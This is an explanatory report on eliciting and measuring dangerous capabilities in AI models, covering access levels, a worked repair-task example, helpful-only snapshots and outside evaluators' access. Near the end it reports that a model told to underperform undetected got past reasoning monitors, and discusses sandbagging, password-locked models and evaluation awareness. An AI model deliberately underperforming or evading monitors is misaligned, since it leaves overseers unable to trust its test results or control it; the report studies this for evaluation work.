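No single check establishes that an ability is absent, so testers can only rule out the other explanations one by one. Two comparisons make a finding of absence more convincing. The first is with a model that has the ability but hides it, such as a password-locked one. If the elicitation method fails on that model too, its failure on the tested model is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. The second is with a model that never had the ability. If the tested model responds to training in the same way, absence becomes the most likely explanation.

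### What each level of access can rule out

The checks a tester can carry out depend on their access, and having one kind of access in the table doesn't guarantee having another. Someone with the released weights may have no earlier checkpoint, and a developer may let a tester use a helpful-only version without giving access to its weights.

| Access | What a tester can do | What this can rule out | What it leaves open |
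|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Reword requests, add examples, read answers | Simple problems of wording or format | Rare successes, suppression, absence |
| Many samples | Measure pass@k with an automatic checker | Success rates above a stated limit, such as 3% after 100 failures | Rarer successes, suppression that prompts don't undo |
| Token probabilities | Measure the probability of a known short answer | A likely answer that sampling missed by chance | Answers with many possible wordings, knowledge that training has made improbable |
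| Fine-tuning service | Train on demonstrations or with rewards | Refusals and simple locks | Deeper suppression, effects of the provider's limits on training |
| Weights | Train freely, change activations, use probes | More kinds of suppression | Methods that nobody has tried |
| Earlier checkpoints | Compare the model before and after each stage | Loss or suppression in a later stage, if the earlier versions can do the test properly | Abilities that earlier versions can't show in the test's format |
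| Helpful-only version | Test without most refusals | Refusal as the main cause | Other suppression, weaknesses of this particular version |

Token probabilities can greatly reduce the amount of sampling a test needs. If a model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, a tester needs about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. With a service that calculates the probability of any text the tester supplies, the tester could find the answer's probability in one step. This works best for short answers with one natural wording, such as a date. The probability of one particular text is of little use for programs, which can be correct in many ways, or for a reasoning model's final answer, which depends on the reasoning before it.

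More access lets testers rule out more explanations for a poor result, but even tests with full access establish only a lower bound on the model's ability. A tester with the weights can report that people with stated skills failed to bring out the ability after a stated amount of effort. That is enough for many decisions, because the people who might misuse the model also have limited time, money and skill.

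### A worked example

Suppose an outside tester wants to know whether a released model can repair faulty programs that control factory machines. The test has 200 problems, and an automatic checker runs each repaired program, so a lucky guess almost never passes. The model solves 24 problems, or 12%. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Illustrative result |
|---|---|
| Released model, one attempt per problem | 12% |
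| The same attempts, leaving out refusals | 20% |
| Refused requests reworded, one attempt per problem | 18% |
| 100 attempts per problem, at least one success | 46% |
| After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations, one attempt | 51% |
| Model known to lack the skill, before and after the same fine-tuning | 0% → 9% |

With 200 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the 12% result is about 8% to 17%. That interval accounts only for chance, and the other explanations can account for much larger differences.

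The tester reads the answers and finds that the model refused 80 of the problems and attempted 120. It solved 24 of those 120, or 20%. This would be the right estimate of its success rate on all 200 problems only if the refused problems were as hard as the rest. Without that assumption, the rate without refusals could be anywhere from 12%, if the model would have failed all 80, to 52%, if it would have solved them all.

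Rewording the refused requests narrows this range. The tester removes some alarming phrases from the 80 requests without adding hints, and the model now attempts all of them and solves 12. In total, it has solved 36 of the 200 problems, or 18%. The refused problems were harder than the others, so leaving them out had slightly overstated the model's ability.

The tester then samples 100 answers to each problem, using the reworded requests where necessary. The model solves 92 problems (46%) at least once. Its average success rate is still about 18%, but someone who sampled this many answers and had a checker could get working repairs for nearly half of the problems.

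The model fails all 100 attempts at each of the other 108 problems. Any one of these problems could still have a success rate of up to about 3%. Combining all 10,800 failures to conclude that the average success rate is below 0.03% would make the rate look lower than it is, because the tester picked out these problems for having no successes. A problem with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of ending up in this group, so a fair estimate of the average needs new attempts at these problems.

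Next, the tester uses a fine-tuning service to train the model on 30 good repairs of other faulty programs. The model now solves 102 of the 200 problems at the first attempt, or 51%. It had solved at most 92 of these before, so at least ten are problems it had failed 100 times. The training did more than remove refusals, but the score doesn't show whether it brought out an ability or taught one.

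The tester can compare the released model with a control model of similar size and general ability whose training data contained nothing about these control programs. Before fine-tuning, the control model solves none of the problems, even with 100 attempts at each. After fine-tuning on the same 30 repairs, it solves 18, or 9%. So 30 examples can teach something to a capable model with no earlier training on these programs, but the released model gained much more, 33 points. Most of that improvement probably came from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

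The tester shouldn't subtract 9 from 33 and report that exactly 24 points were hidden, because a model that knows a related programming language might learn faster from the same examples even if it had never learned the skill itself. If the control had risen to 45%, the 51% would have been very weak evidence about what the released model knew before.

Suppose instead that fine-tuning had left the released model at 18%. The tester would need the opposite kind of control, a similar model trained to show this skill only when given a password. If the 30 demonstrations brought out the skill in that model without the password, the released model's lack of improvement would be fairly good evidence that it couldn't do much better than 18%. If they didn't, the tester would have learned mainly that the method was too weak to bring out a hidden skill.

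The models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained without documents on biological threats can serve as good controls for some questions in biology, but few such models exist. An older open-weight model that clearly lacks the skill is a cheaper substitute, but if it learns little from the demonstrations, that may be because it is worse at learning in general.

In the example, the figure for the model's ability depends on who is using it. An ordinary user would see about 12%, someone who rewords requests 18%, and someone with a checker and 100 attempts 46%. A tester who reports only one of these figures should say which kind of user it describes.

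### When elicitation training teaches the skill

The opposite mistake is to treat a high score after training as a measure of the released model. A tester who trains a model on a thousand worked solutions may have taught it the skill. In the sandbagging test by Taylor and colleagues, even training on a single demonstration improved some models that had not been made to underperform. The new score then measures the tester's modified model, and people who use the released version may never see similar performance.

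Donoway and colleagues point out that bringing out a latent ability may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources could do it. Teaching a new ability, by contrast, requires information that may be hard to obtain. Their measure, excess description length, estimates how much information the training supplied. Calculating it requires records of the training, but testers without them can at least report the score before training, the number and source of the demonstrations, any overlap with the test problems, and the gain in a control model.

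Which score matters for safety depends on who can train the model. If the weights are secret and there is no fine-tuning service, only the developer, or someone who steals the weights, could repeat the tester's training, so the scores that ordinary users can reach with prompts and repeated attempts matter more. If the weights are public, as with gpt-oss, it makes little difference to the risk whether the training revealed the skill or taught it.

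A closed model can move from one situation to the other without any change to its weights. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the opening of a fine-tuning service among the changes that could justify new tests after release, along with new tools, longer context windows and third-party advances that let users get more out of a model.

### Which versions developers test

Developers can avoid many of these problems because they have every version of their own models. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it tested several snapshots, which are versions saved during training. Refusals were likely to lower scores in tests where experts tried to get dangerous help, in trials of how much the model helped people, and in automated tests related to known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for several of these.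 It ran the automated tests related to novel weapons on the final version.

The helpful-only snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects that some weaknesses experts noticed, such as overoptimistic plans and a lack of new ideas, were more pronounced in this snapshot than in the final model.

Anthropic relied partly on the stand-in's weaknesses to conclude that the final model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. If the stand-in was weaker than the final model, the test made the final model look safer than it was. Anthropic argues that the final model shows similar weaknesses, but acknowledges that the problem modestly reduces its confidence.

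Testing a helpful-only version can also be inconclusive because the test is too easy. On the influence campaign test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and no longer distinguished well between strong models. Anthropic still used the test for Claude Opus 5.5, and found that a variant of that model with reduced safety training did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

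When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, a developer can act as if the model has it. Anthropic finds it hard to tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it treats the model as having this ability and applies the corresponding safeguards. This is reasonable when a test score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, because a score close to a danger threshold could easily be an underestimate.

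OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests the model's responses to harmful requests without the filters and other safeguards that normally surround it. The model still has its refusal training in these tests, so they measure how it behaves, not the most it could do. OpenAI used maximum reasoning effort in its capability tests of the GPT-5.6 models, which addresses one cause of low scores but not refusals or suppression.

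A developer also has to consider whether a model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that when it instructed Astra to underperform without being detected, the model could get past the systems that monitor its reasoning. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use and found no deliberate underperformance. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how well the monitoring works. Recent models also often suspect that a task is a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this suspicion shaping a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but gave little indication of how it changed the model's behaviour.

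### What outside testers receive

Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, under a framework it uses to comply with a Californian law on advanced AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, published in July 2025, developers should use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time. When the concern is misuse, testers' efforts should match what realistic misusers could achieve. For monitoring after release, developers should also generally give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

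Outside testers have had anywhere from no time before a release to more than 20 business days. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, an interface that lets programs send prompts to a model. METR had hoped for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on earlier trends, weaknesses in the model's open-ended research, and some information from Anthropic.

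The next evaluation relied more on information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and could read the model's reasoning, but its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) combined its own tests of an early snapshot with information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary before METR approved it. Such information can cover far more than an outsider could test in two weeks, but its value depends on how well the developer ran its own tests.

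Outside tests have often covered only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for AI companies, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this, since it has been working to become such an evaluator. Apollo mainly argues that dangerous behaviour can arise inside a company long before release. Earlier access would also help outsiders interpret low scores, because they could see whether an ability disappeared during post-training and ask what the developer had trained the model not to do.

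Some developers have begun to move in this direction. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
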